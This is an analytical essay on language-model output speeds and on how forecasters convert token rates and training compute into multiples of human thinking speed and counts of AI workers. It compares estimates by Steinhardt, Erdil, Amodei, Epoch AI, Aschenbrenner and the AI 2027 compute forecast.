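| Model and service | Source | Tokens per second | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | *Claude Debuts Another Opus* | 52.8 | 18.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Artificial Analysis | 55 to 69 | 14.5 to 18.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max), higher figure | Artificial Analysis | 71 | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* | 78.1 | 12.8 |
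| GPT-6 Astra (Fast) | Vercel | 84 | 11.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | MEO Advisors | 358 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | OpenAI | up to 750 | 1.3 |
| Mercury 2 (diffusion) | MEO Advisors | 1,075 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B on Cerebras CS-4 | Hart | 2,100 to 2,500 | 0.40 to 0.48 |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq | Hart | up to 3,431 | 0.29 |

Erdil's 50 tokens per second is thus still a fair guide to the standard speed of a flagship model, almost three years later, but it is no longer an upper limit. In October 2024, nine months after Erdil's post, Willison showed a Cerebras system running Llama 3.1 70B at 2,000 tokens per second. GPUs have also exceeded 50 tokens per second. The DeepSeek V4 Pro run that Morph relayed reached 216 with a single request on the machine.

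Specialised hardware also takes less than 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, the lower limit for the A100. Like Llama 2 70B, Llama 3.3 70B takes about 320 serial steps per token. If the Cerebras system produces one token per pass, each step takes 1.3 to 1.5 microseconds. If it uses speculative decoding, each step takes longer. Even at this speed, a 1 GHz clock ticks more than a thousand times per step and at least 400,000 times per token, so Erdil's main point against the clock-speed argument still holds.

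Some of the fastest services owe their speed partly to a smaller model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) announced a coding model that writes more than 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, but the model is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex. When Willison asked both models to draw a pelican on a bicycle, the full model was significantly slower but drew a much better pelican. OpenAI's Ultrafast comparison is stronger evidence about hardware because it uses the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at both speeds.

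### How fast a model reads its prompt

A model reads its prompt in parallel, so arithmetic limits its reading speed and memory hardly matters. *How fast can an LLM go?* finds this in every configuration it examines, even with a single request. Each token takes about two operations per active weight, or 98 billion operations for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the hardware in the batch-size example, that model could read at most about 40,000 tokens per second.

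The same hardware could write at most 137 tokens per second for one user. Its ceiling for reading a prompt is 295 times higher, and 295 is also the batch size at which arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, begins to limit speed. A long prompt works like a very large batch from one user because the model processes its tokens together.

GPT-6 Astra accepts at most a million tokens. A model reading 20,000 tokens per second, roughly the speed in the run that Morph relayed, would read that many in 50 seconds. It would probably take somewhat longer, because comparing each token with earlier ones takes more work as the text gets longer. A person reading 6 tokens per second would need 46 hours.

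The wait before an answer appears is a poor measure of how fast a model reads its prompt. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports a 214-second wait before the first token of the answer, which includes the time the model spends writing its hidden chain of thought.

Reading a prompt and writing output strain different parts of a chip, so operators can run them on different machines. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) describes a service in which GPUs read the prompt and Cerebras wafers write the output. Cerebras says the service produces five times as many tokens per megawatt at the same writing speed. The cost of fast output can therefore fall a lot while the speed stays the same.

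### Steinhardt's trade between speed and throughput

Steinhardt also derived a rule for how much faster each copy of a model can run if the operator uses chips less efficiently. If the operator accepts a k-fold loss of throughput, each copy can run k² times as fast. The rule follows from how three quantities shrink when the operator cuts the work into smaller pieces.

Suppose each chip holds a square block of weights with m rows and m columns, and processes b requests together. For each multiplication, it has to do the following:

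- perform 2m²b arithmetic operations
- move 2m² + 4mb bytes to and from its memory
- send and receive 4mb bytes over the network

The slowest of these sets the time. An efficient operator makes m and b just large enough that the arithmetic takes at least as long as moving the data. If both are then divided by k, the arithmetic shrinks by a factor of k³, but the data on each route shrinks only by k², because each data term contains two shrinking factors instead of three. Moving data becomes the bottleneck, and the step takes 1/k² as long. The chip does 1/k³ as much arithmetic in that time, so it works at 1/k of its former rate.

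With k = 5, a model that ran at 5 times human speed would run at 125 times human speed, but total output would fall to a fifth. For example, a company running 1,000 copies at the lower speed would produce as many tokens as 5,000 people. At the higher speed, the same chips would run 8 copies and produce as many tokens as 1,000 people. In general, the chips that run one faster copy could run k³ slower ones.

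The operator has to shrink the batch and the blocks together. If the operator only cuts the number of requests, each chip still has to read the same weights, which is why a batch of one was hardly faster than a batch of 256 in Steinhardt's small example. Smaller blocks require k² times as many chips for each running group. Starting from Steinhardt's 512 to 2,048 GPUs, k = 5 would require 12,800 to 51,200 GPUs, all working on the same few streams of text and connected by a network that can route small messages quickly.

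The rule also assumes that the chips are busy to begin with. Attention, the part of a model that looks back over earlier text, makes it difficult to keep them busy because every request has its own history. The chip can't read one history and share it across the batch, as it does with weights. Steinhardt suggests that long contexts might hold utilisation down to 10%. An operator at that level has already lost the utilisation that k = 10 would require giving up, so can't trade it away again for speed.

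Fixed delays are the tightest constraint, and Steinhardt leaves them out of the formula. On the A100 cluster, a multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, of which 1.5 is delay that smaller blocks don't reduce. Making the other 3 microseconds 25 times shorter leaves about 1.6 in total, so k = 5 would make the multiplication less than 3 times as fast, rather than 25 times. An operator who starts at Erdil's 100 microseconds would gain more, because with the same delay the total falls to about 5.4 microseconds, which is 18 times as fast.

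Measurements suggest that raising speed often reduces output per chip much more than the rule predicts. When SemiAnalysis measured a tenfold gain in users' speed, output per chip fell to a thirtieth, whereas the rule predicts about a third. Fast modes look more favourable. Anthropic charges twice as much for a gain of 2.5 times with Fable 5.2, and the rule predicts that such a gain should reduce output per chip by a factor of 1.6. But in July 2026 the price of a similar gain was six times the standard rate, and prices depend on demand and competition as well as on how many chips sit idle. For gains of two or three times, k² may be a usable approximation. A forecast that relies on k = 5 needs hardware with much shorter delays than the GPU clusters for which Steinhardt derived the rule.

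## Turning token rates into claims about thinking speed

Published estimates of how fast AI thinks range from about 1 to 100 times human speed. They differ partly because models have become faster over the years, but forecasters also chose different human rates, and most left the work terms out of the formula.

### Steinhardt's forecast of five times human speed

Jacob Steinhardt, who derived the k² rule for trading throughput against speed, published one of the most detailed conversions in a 2023 forecast of language models in 2030. His colleague Lev McKinney timed the models available in 2023 by asking each one to count from 1 to n, with n rising from 100 to 1,900 in steps of 100, and cutting it off after n tokens. McKinney then fitted a straight line to the times. The slope gives the time per token, and the intercept gives the fixed wait before the model starts.

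Fitting the line matters most for short outputs. Suppose a model takes two seconds to start and then 0.12 seconds per token. It needs 14 seconds for 100 tokens, so simple division gives about 7 tokens per second, although the model writes more than 8 per second once it starts. Counting produces some of the most predictable text, so repeating the experiment on a service with speculative decoding would probably show a higher speed than users get on ordinary prose.

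In early April 2023, GPT-4 wrote 493 tokens per minute and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 1,641. Steinhardt compared these rates with Korba's figure of 380 words per minute for clipped inner speech, which is about 500 tokens. GPT-4 was therefore about as fast as a human, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was a little over three times as fast. By the time Steinhardt published, two months later, GPT-4 had sped up to 12 tokens per second (720 per minute), or 1.4 times the human rate.

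Steinhardt preferred 380 words per minute partly because other human rates seemed to be close to it, with reading at 300 and listening at about 400. Better data put both of those rates below 300, so Korba's experiment is the only remaining support for the figure.

For 2030, Steinhardt's median forecast was 5 times human speed, with a 25th to 75th percentile range of 0.5 to 20 that Steinhardt thought was probably too narrow. Larger models run more slowly, while better chips and software speed them up, and after more than ten hours with the data Steinhardt still couldn't tell which effect would be larger. Steinhardt therefore chose 5 because users would gain little from extra speed beyond roughly that point, not because a trend predicted it.

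Commercial services passed Steinhardt's median forecast well before 2030. By his measure, Claude Opus 5 runs at 6.3 times human speed, at 52.8 tokens per second, and DeepSeek V4 Pro runs at 9.4 times human speed. The comparison slightly favors the models, since the forecast was for operators who maximize the total output of their chips. DeepSeek came closer to that condition in February 2025, when it gave its users 20 to 22 tokens per second, about 2.5 times human speed. OpenAI's Ultrafast service reaches 90 times human speed on Cerebras hardware. Steinhardt expected speeds of that order to be possible, but through the k² rule.

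### Three human rates, three answers

The writer Gilmore uses a unit called the "thought-hour", which counts 10,000 tokens as an hour of human thinking. On that basis Gilmore puts GPT-4 at 24 times human speed, while Steinhardt found that it was level with people. Most of the gap comes from the token rate for GPT-4. Gilmore's multiple implies 240,000 tokens per hour, or 67 per second, which is eight times the rate McKinney measured in April 2023. The rest comes from the human rate, which is 30,000 tokens per hour in Steinhardt's calculation and 10,000 in Gilmore's. With Steinhardt's human rate, Gilmore's GPT-4 would be eight times as fast as a person.

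Ten thousand tokens an hour is 125 words per minute. This is slower than ordinary speech, but nobody keeps up inner speech for a full hour. If a person talks silently in 26% of moments, the average in Hurlburt's sampling studies, and does so at Korba's 380 words per minute, they produce about 7,900 tokens an hour. Gilmore's figure is therefore reasonable as an hourly average for inner speech, and Steinhardt's is reasonable as the rate during a burst of it. Neither figure includes thinking without words.

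In *The Window is One Work Week*, the blogger prerat takes a third rate, 150 words per minute, from ordinary speech and treats each word as one token for simplicity. Prerat uses it to measure an agent's time by how much text fits in its context window, rather than to measure clock speed, because an agent stops between turns and waits for builds and tests that run no faster for it than for a person. A usable window of 200,000 tokens comes to a little over 20 hours, about a working week of focused thought at 4 or 5 hours a day. At Steinhardt's 500 tokens per minute, the same window comes to less than 7 hours.

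The table applies each human rate to the same models. Where the rate came as words, it uses the forecaster's own conversion to tokens.

| Model and speed | Steinhardt: 500 tokens per minute | Gilmore: 167 tokens per minute | prerat: 150 tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2023 (8.2 tokens per second) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 (52.8) | 6.3 | 19 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (78.1) | 9.4 | 28 | 31 |
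| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast (up to 750) | 90 | 270 | 300 |

The answer varies by a factor of about three with the choice of person, and by a factor of fourteen with the choice of service between the second row and the last. Two people who agree about human thought can therefore reach very different estimates if one assumes a standard service and the other assumes specialised hardware.

### Amodei's 10 to 100 times

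The most widely repeated multiple comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he reprints the definition of "powerful AI" from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Such a system can, among other things, "absorb information and generate actions at roughly 10–100x human speed", although slow software or the physical world may limit its speed.

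In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that AI systems of the time could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20 seconds, which he estimated was 10 to 100 times as fast as people. Measured human rates support this range. If a page has 300 to 500 words, a person reading at Brysbaert's average of 238 words per minute needs 76 to 126 seconds, so a model that takes 2 seconds reads 38 to 63 times as fast. A person composing at 19 words per minute needs 16 to 26 minutes, so a model that takes 20 seconds writes 47 to 79 times as fast.

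A page in 20 seconds is 900 to 1,500 words per minute, only 2.4 to 3.9 times the 380 words per minute that Steinhardt uses for human inner speech. That multiple is well below Amodei's range, although the same output rate falls comfortably within the range when compared with human writing speed. The footnote also describes 2024 systems handling a page of text, whereas the definition describes a future system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners and works on tasks for days or weeks. Applying the footnote's multiple to that future system assumes that harder work would slow the machine and the person equally.

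In the 2026 essay, Amodei imagines a country of 50 million such geniuses. He writes that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans", and in the same sentence that the country can take ten cognitive actions for each of ours. These figures differ by a factor of at least 20, so a reader who quotes only one could give a very different forecast depending on which they choose. Delays could reconcile the two. If a person spends a tenth of their time on a task waiting, and the AI can't shorten that wait, then an AI that thinks 200 times as fast finishes the task only about ten times as fast.

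### What a machine token is worth

Steinhardt warned that a model's words per minute aren't directly comparable to a person's. Models are wordy, so each of their words conveys less than a human's, and the comparison overstates their speed. But much of what they write is finished text, such as code or an argument with references, which a person would produce far more slowly than inner speech.

Both effects can occur in a single request. Suppose a model running at 50 tokens per second writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning in full sentences and then a 1,000-token report. It takes 80 seconds to reason and 20 to write. Suppose a person would do the same reasoning in Korba's condensed inner speech, where one word stands for about eleven. The person needs about 270 words of inner speech, which takes 43 seconds, and then 39 minutes to compose the report at a keyboard. The model is 24 times as fast as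 the person if the client wants the report, but takes nearly twice as long if the client only wants the answer.

No single adjustment to the value of a token would correct both results. Using 380 words per minute treats everything the model writes as clipped inner speech, which undervalues the tokens in the report and overvalues those in the reasoning.

The same problem arises with code. A commenter on Erdil's post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* pointed out that 50 tokens per second is about five lines of code per second, or 18,000 lines an hour. Leaving quality aside, the commenter put that at easily 100 times what an average developer writes, but conceded that models at the time could produce little besides boilerplate and code for brand-new projects. Developers also spend time working out which lines not to write, and a line count doesn't measure that work.

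Converting tokens to words adds a smaller error. Steinhardt used OpenAI's rule of thumb of four tokens for three words, but suspected that three tokens for two words, or even two tokens per word, was more realistic. At two tokens per word, GPT-4's 493 tokens per minute come to 247 words, which lowers its estimated speed from parity with humans to 0.65 of the human rate. Later tokenisers, such as those in Anthropic's recent models, have moved towards more tokens per word. This change affects forecasts that fix the human rate in tokens, as Gilmore's does, more than those that fix it in words, because 10,000 tokens represent less human thought when a tokeniser splits words into smaller pieces.

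Wordiness could matter much more. At Steinhardt's rate, an eight-hour day of human thought is 240,000 tokens. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, an EA Forum post, proposes tracking whether future systems can produce a human workday's worth of output using no more than the low millions or low tens of millions of tokens. If a day's work took 2.4 million tokens, ten times the number at Steinhardt's rate, a model rated at 9.4 times human speed would need slightly longer than a working day to do it in a single chain.

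People who use Steinhardt's number tend to leave out his warnings. One commenter under Erdil's post called the forecast a serious attempt at the question and concluded from it that machines would be more than 100 times as fast as people at the serial thinking that matters most when AI speeds up AI research. Steinhardt had advised against picturing a "sped-up human" and suggested picturing a sped-up worker with an odd mix of skills, quick at some hard tasks and unable to do some easy ones.

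### Does a calculator think faster than GPT-4?

Token rate is hard to treat as a measure of thinking, because the least capable model in Steinhardt's timings was also the fastest. Pythia-70M, the smallest model tested, generated 31,809 tokens per minute, or 64 times the human rate. It is a research model with 70 million weights that can barely produce a coherent paragraph. The largest Pythia model tested, with 12 billion weights, generated 1,801 tokens per minute.

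Erdil based a general objection on this trade-off between speed and quality. A designer can make a model produce tokens faster by removing layers, but the tokens get worse, and random tokens would be the fastest of all. GPT-3.5 wrote faster than GPT-4, yet Erdil thought it fair to call GPT-4 the faster thinker on any difficult task. Anyone who concludes from output speed that GPT-4 thinks faster than a human should also conclude that a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. Erdil concluded that a single scale of thinking speed wasn't worth having.

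The exchange began when a commenter claimed that whenever AI has been able to do a task at all, it has done it far faster than a human. Erdil replied that "far faster" was too broad. A computer multiplies 32-bit integers at least ten billion times as fast as a person, but Erdil estimated that a language model writes text about 20 times as fast. A rule that fits both cases is almost no help in predicting how much faster AI will be at the next task.

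One commenter accepted that a calculator is faster than GPT-4 and did not see this as a problem. The commenter argued that one system can be faster than another at a task only if both can do it. For a general comparison, the commenter proposed using the hardest tasks that both can do, and estimated that language models were 10 to 100 times as fast as people on those tasks, but gave no timings.

This definition handles the calculator well, since a calculator shares only arithmetic with a person and can't be faster at anything else. It also makes "thinking speed" measurable. But the set of hardest shared tasks changes as models improve. In January 2024 it included short programs. By January 2026, according to Amodei, some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to AI. A model that has just become able to do a task is likely to need long reasoning and several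 attempts, so it may be slow. Suppose a model writes a function 50 times as fast as a person, and then a better version redesigns a whole program in half the time a person would take. The ratio on the hardest shared task has dropped from 50 to 2, although the model has become more useful and no slower at anything. The commenter foresaw a version of this, and wrote that AIs that relied on search might become slower than people at hard tasks while staying faster at easy ones. Models that write a long chain of thought before they answer have since moved partly in that direction.

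Another commenter agreed with Erdil about the AI of 2024. Language models and brains did different things at different speeds, and the commenter didn't know what comparing those speeds would mean. But the commenter disagreed about future AI, expecting that an AI would someday be able to found and run a company and would do every part of the job 10 to 100 times as fast as a good human founder, including looking up tax law, drafting a job advert, shortlisting offices, redesigning the product after early feedback, and deciding what to do next. The estimate excluded time spent waiting for other people, and the commenter acknowledged that such an AI might be decades away.

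A whole job is a better unit than a token because the time it takes already reflects wordiness, false starts and the value of each step. But the estimate of 10 to 100 was a judgement about algorithms that didn't exist yet. Gwern argues in support that no law of nature requires a human-level AI to think at human speed, given how much faster circuits switch than neurons. That argument allows for a large multiple but doesn't establish its size.

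Erdil conceded more than the tone of the debate suggests. He would probably agree that for any given task some AI system, with enough computing power, would eventually be 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expected the speed-up to come from better software and greater throughput rather than from short delays inside the chip. On this reading, the two disagree mainly about the cause of the speed-up.

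### Counting arithmetic instead of tokens

Erdil preferred to compare AI systems and brains by how much arithmetic they do. He took a common estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and estimated that a leading model uses 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations per token. Such a model could therefore write 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second if it had as much computing capacity as a brain. A single stream at 50 tokens per second uses between 0.5% and 5% of that capacity, and Erdil concluded that the models of 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

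One commenter objected that the two counts measure different things. The chip's figure counts operations it can perform for whoever programs it, while the brain's figure estimates its internal activity, and some other process might reach the same conclusions with much less arithmetic. Erdil replied that it is still worth knowing how much computation a system uses as it stands, even if somebody may later find a way that needs less.

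The objection is stronger now. DeepSeek V4 Pro needs about 98 billion operations per token, so at 78.1 tokens per second one copy uses less than 1% of the brain's estimated capacity. It would be odd to conclude that the model thinks at under a hundredth of human speed when it can draft a page in under ten seconds. Counting operations avoids the problem of wordy output, but it requires an assumption about how much useful thought each operation produces, and nobody has measured that for a brain.

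### Chess programs in 1997

Erdil offered chess as a case where a machine could match the best humans only by taking much longer than they do. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which ran on a supercomputer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Programs on ordinary computers had Elo ratings of 2,400 to 2,500, against about 2,800 for Kasparov. With a gap that size, the weaker player can expect 9% to 15% of the points. Erdil argued that those programs would also have reached Kasparov's level if they had been given vastly more time per move.

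Erdil also used chess to explain why people seldom notice slow machines. Nobody announces that a computer has learned a game until it wins under normal conditions, and by then it no longer needs a year for each move. He accepted that machines often go quickly from much slower than people to much faster, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls steeply from year to year. A forecaster who looks only at finished successes will miss the slow phase, and a new ability that matters for AI research could also go through one.

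A commenter who had studied the history of computer chess doubted that extra time would have helped so much. Home computers in 1997 might have had 16 megabytes of memory, which a long search would soon fill. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, strong humans had gained more from the extra time than programs, because the humans could tell which few lines of play deserved deep analysis. Programs did best in quick games, which left people no time to plan.

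Erdil gave the machine extra time and kept the human on a normal clock, which is the right way to test whether a machine can reach a given standard slowly. The commenter gave both sides the same extra time, which shows how each side's play improves with more time. No one in the thread produced a game record that would settle how long a 1997 home computer needed to equal Kasparov. But a program of that period had no single speed ratio to humans, even within chess. It could beat a club player with a few seconds of calculation per move, it needed far longer to challenge a grandmaster, and it might have fallen further behind a correspondence player with days to think the longer they both took.

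## Counting AI workers and AI researchers

Claims that a company could run thousands or millions of AI workers are based on estimating the total output of a set of chips and dividing it by the output that counts as one person's. Estimates for OpenAI in 2025 alone range from about 100,000 to about 300 million workers.

A headcount of AI workers doesn't measure how fast each copy runs, and it depends on how many hours each worker is assumed to work. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, while a chip can run for all 8,760. An AI that runs nonstop at human speed therefore does about 4.4 working years of work in a year. Some estimates count AIs that run nonstop and others count workers with eight-hour days, so the estimates are hard to compare.

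### Reusing the chips that trained the model

A company that has just trained a model can use the same chips to run it. The arithmetic used in training would be enough to run the model for a very long time. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating one, because the chips must also work back through the layers to adjust the weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the same arithmetic could have generated about 900 billion.

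Steinhardt's 2023 forecast converted that total into human time, using 500 tokens per minute as the rate of human inner speech. At that rate, 900 billion tokens take 3,400 years. For a leading model in 2030, he estimated 1.8 million years, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million. These figures count every hour of the year. In working years of 2,000 hours, GPT-3's total is about 15,000 and the 2030 model's is about 7.9 million.

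To get from GPT-3 to 2030, Steinhardt assumed a training run with 33,000 times as much arithmetic. Under the standard scaling rule, developers should enlarge the model and its training text by equal factors, so each grows about 180-fold. Only the growth in text raises the ratio of training to running costs, and it brings the total to 620,000 years. GPT-3 was also about four times too large for its training budget. Correcting that gives 2.5 million years, which Steinhardt then reduced because developers may run short of text. (His central factors, 100 for growth and 4 for the correction, actually multiply out to about 1.4 million years, but that is a small discrepancy beside the width of his range.)

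The number of AI workers implied by a total in human-years depends on how quickly the company gets through the work. Suppose the chips took 1.2 years to train the model, the longest run Steinhardt considered. They would need about as long again to do the 1.8 million years of thinking, which is equivalent to 1.5 million people working at once. Running each copy at five times human speed wouldn't shorten this, because it doesn't raise the chips' total output. To finish in 2.4 months, as Steinhardt wrote such copies could, the company would need six times as many chips, or a training run that itself took only 2.4 months.

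Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, estimated a far larger workforce. It drew on a report by Ajeya Cotra that uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing human-level AI will need. Karnofsky assumed 10³⁰ operations to train the first such system and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run it. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to several hundred million copies for a year each. Steinhardt later gave Karnofsky's figure as 100 million, which understates it.

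Steinhardt thought that even 100 million was too high, and that a training run of that size would support about 18 million copies. The estimates of 18 million and 300 million differ because they assume different amounts of computation to run each copy. Steinhardt's numbers imply that a copy running at human speed in 2030 would need about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, close to Karnofsky's assumption. But Karnofsky's training run is 100 times larger than Steinhardt's, so by the scaling rule it would produce a model ten times larger, and each copy would need ten times as much computation. Karnofsky's copies need less than this because he set the computation per copy at a tenth of Cotra's central estimate.

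Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the method to GPT-4. He calculated that its training compute, spread over 115 days, could generate 3 million tokens per second, enough to run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each. In that time the copies would do about 95,000 years of thinking, not far below Steinhardt's estimate of 130,000 for GPT-4. Amodei similarly writes that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run "millions of instances" of it, and that this matches the size of the computing clusters expected by about 2027. He expects these instances to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so a million of them would count as 10 to 100 million workers.

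### Dividing by the brain's computing power

An analyst can also estimate the number of AI workers without counting tokens, by dividing a company's computing power by an estimate of the brain's. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI did this for OpenAI as a check on another method. Epoch estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, and that these could do about 10²⁵ operations a day. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations per second, that equals the computing power of about 100,000 brains.

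The result depends heavily on the brain figure. With the 10¹⁴ that Karnofsky used, the same chips could run about a million.

Like Erdil's count of arithmetic, the method assumes that each operation yields as much thought in a model as in a brain. Epoch estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship at the time, used 100 to 600 billion operations per token. At 500 tokens per minute, a copy would need 200 to 1,200 times fewer operations per second than the estimate for the brain. The method therefore greatly undercounts the available workers if a copy can do the job at that pace, and it still gives 100,000 workers if no model can do the job.

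### Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers

The main estimate in Epoch AI's post divides the tokens OpenAI produces in a day by the tokens one worker would need. Epoch combined two calculations to get the first number. One, based on its figures for chips and for operations per token, gave 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The other, based on usage data, gave about 20 trillion. ChatGPT was sending around 4 billion messages a day, and Epoch assumed an average of 4,000 tokens for each. It then added a quarter for customers who reach the models through their own software. The combined median was 19 trillion.

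Epoch again had two candidates for the second number, and these differ by much more. If inner speech runs at 380 words per minute, a working day is 240,000 tokens, which gives about 80 million workers. This assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth exactly one token of human thought.

The other candidate comes from tests by METR, an organisation that measures which tasks AI systems can complete and how long the same tasks take people. On tasks that take a person an hour, such as debugging a program, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. Eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI's output would equal the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

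Epoch mixed the two because neither fits every task. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than you would estimate from a human translator's thinking time, but it needs many more than you would estimate that way for METR's software tasks. The mixture has a median of 7 million workers and a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

Epoch limits the claim to tasks that AI can already do, so 7 million digital workers could not replace 7 million employees. The number is still large compared with the 2.1 million staff of the world's biggest employer, or the total of around 10,000 people that Epoch guesses the leading AI laboratories employ.

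Epoch also says that the brain method gives a result about 500 times smaller than its own. That doesn't match its numbers, since 7 million is about 70 times 100,000, and 80 million is about 800 times. The two counts also use different working hours. The 100,000 brains run day and night, so they could fill about 350,000 eight-hour shifts. On equal hours, Epoch's median is about 20 times the brain estimate, or twice the estimate if we use Karnofsky's lower figure for the brain.

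*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) follows Epoch's approach but counts researchers. Using figures of 10 trillion tokens a day for OpenAI and 500,000 tokens for a researcher's day, it estimates 20 million researchers, with a factor of ten either way. The 500,000 is the average output of models in a benchmark of AI research tasks, on runs of up to eight hours. This basis is weaker than it seems because it measures how much a model wrote before it stopped or ran out of time, so a model that gives up early, or does poor work in few words, makes the workforce look bigger. The paper also assumes that AI systems with expert ability will cost about as much to run as today's.

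### Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known estimate of this kind in 2024. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his *Situational Awareness*, predicts that by 2027 a leading company could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, day and night. A footnote gives the calculation, which uses prices instead of chip specifications. Aschenbrenner expected tens of millions of chips comparable to Nvidia's A100, each renting for about $1 an hour. At GPT-4 Turbo's price, $1 bought about 33,000 tokens, so 30 million chips would produce a trillion tokens an hour.

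He then assumed that people think at 100 tokens per minute, or 6,000 an hour. Dividing by that rate gives 167 million researchers, which he rounded to 200 million and halved to leave chips free for experiments.

Aschenbrenner's human rate is a fifth of the one Steinhardt and Epoch use. At 500 tokens per minute, the same chips would support about 17 million researchers. Aschenbrenner calls his rate a rough estimate based on one's internal monologue, and like Gilmore's, it may be reasonable as an hourly average. But combining his headcount with someone else's speed multiple mixes two different human rates. For instance, he describes GPT-4 at its release as running at about 5 times human speed, while Steinhardt, using nearly the same token rate for the model, put it at about human speed.

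Another footnote makes an arithmetic error when it uses Steinhardt's k² rule to exchange copies for speed. Aschenbrenner starts with 100 million researchers, supposes that each copy runs at 5 times human speed, and concludes that the company could instead run a million copies at about 100 times human speed. Those million copies would also do the work of 100 million people, so the company would gain speed without reducing the total work. Aschenbrenner mistakenly treats 100 million human-equivalents as 100 million copies. At 5 times human speed, 20 million copies would do that much work. Steinhardt's rule turns those into 160,000 copies at 125 times human speed, which would do the work of 20 million people.

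Situational Awareness then predicts that, soon after AI research is automated, there will be 100 million AI researchers each working at 100 times human speed, which would equal 10 billion human researchers. The extra factor of 100 comes from efficiency gains that Aschenbrenner expects the automated researchers to find. As evidence, he cites Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which came out a year after the original GPT-4 and ran about ten times as fast, with similar results on reasoning tests.

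### Copies and speed in the AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research. A supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), estimates how many copies of its AI such a company could run and how fast. It is the most explicit public model of the choice between running more copies and running them faster.

The calculation uses 1,000 specialised chips that Dean expected in 2027, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory that it can read at 720 terabytes per second. The model has 10 trillion weights, which take up 5 terabytes on each chip. After the weights and a small reserve, each chip has 11 terabytes left for the stored history of the texts in progress. If those texts average 20,000 tokens, each history takes 25 gigabytes, so a chip can hold 440 of them, one for each running copy of the model. To write one more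 token for every copy, the chip has to read the weights and all the histories. That is 16 terabytes, which it can read 45 times per second. A thousand chips therefore run 440,000 copies, each writing 45 tokens per second.

To increase speed, Dean spreads each instance of the model over ten chips and gives it only ten texts to work on. With ten times the bandwidth, the ten chips read 5.3 terabytes for each token and reach 1,350 tokens per second. The thousand chips then run 1,000 copies, each 30 times as fast, but total output falls by a factor of about 15. Under Steinhardt's rule, the same speedup would reduce total output by a factor of 5 or 6.

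Most of that loss comes at the fast end. For the first quarter of 2027, Dean gives the company 4,000 of these chips and expects it to run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second. Each chip then produces about 17,000 tokens per second in total, compared with 20,000 in the slowest arrangement. Under Dean's assumptions, the first fivefold gain in speed reduces output by only 13%, because splitting the weights over several chips leaves each chip with much less to read. Going from 230 to 1,350 tokens per second removes more than nine-tenths of the remaining output. The small initial loss depends on chips exchanging results without delay, which Dean assumes but GPU clusters don't achieve.

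The table gives Dean's figures. The last column is total tokens divided by the human rate in Dean's summary, 10 words (about 13.3 tokens) per second.

| Case | Copies | Tokens per second for each copy | Human-equivalents, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips, most copies | 440,000 | 45 | 1.5 million |
| 1,000 chips, highest speed | 1,000 | 1,350 | 100,000 |
| First quarter of 2027 (4,000 chips) | 300,000 | 230 | 5.2 million |
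| Last quarter of 2027 (10,000 chips) | 600,000 | 430 | 19 million |
| Summary, end of 2027 | 1 million | about 670 | 50 million |

Dean describes the first-quarter case as about 20 times human thinking speed, but this human rate gives a ratio of 17. Steinhardt's human rate of 500 tokens per minute would give a ratio of nearly 28.

The last two rows both describe late 2027, but the summary has more than twice as many human-equivalents. It gives a million copies at 50 times human speed, while the table in the body of the forecast gives 600,000 at about 32 times. Dean doesn't explain the gap. The most likely reason is that the table gives averages for each quarter, while the summary describes the very end of the year, after AI researchers have made the model much more efficient. In the forecast the model shrinks from 10 trillion weights in the spring to 2 trillion in the last quarter, so a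 few weeks could make a large difference. The figure of a million copies at 50 times human speed comes from the end of a hypothetical explosion in efficiency. The forecast for the first quarter is less speculative.

Together, these copies use only 6% of the company's computing power. Dean keeps the share low because running more AI researchers would leave too few chips for their experiments.

The AI 2027 scenario uses another conversion. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which the scenario equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. That is equivalent to 1.5 million such coders at normal speed, or 7.5 per copy. Dean's token speed for the same quarter implies 17 per copy.

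### The world's supply of tokens

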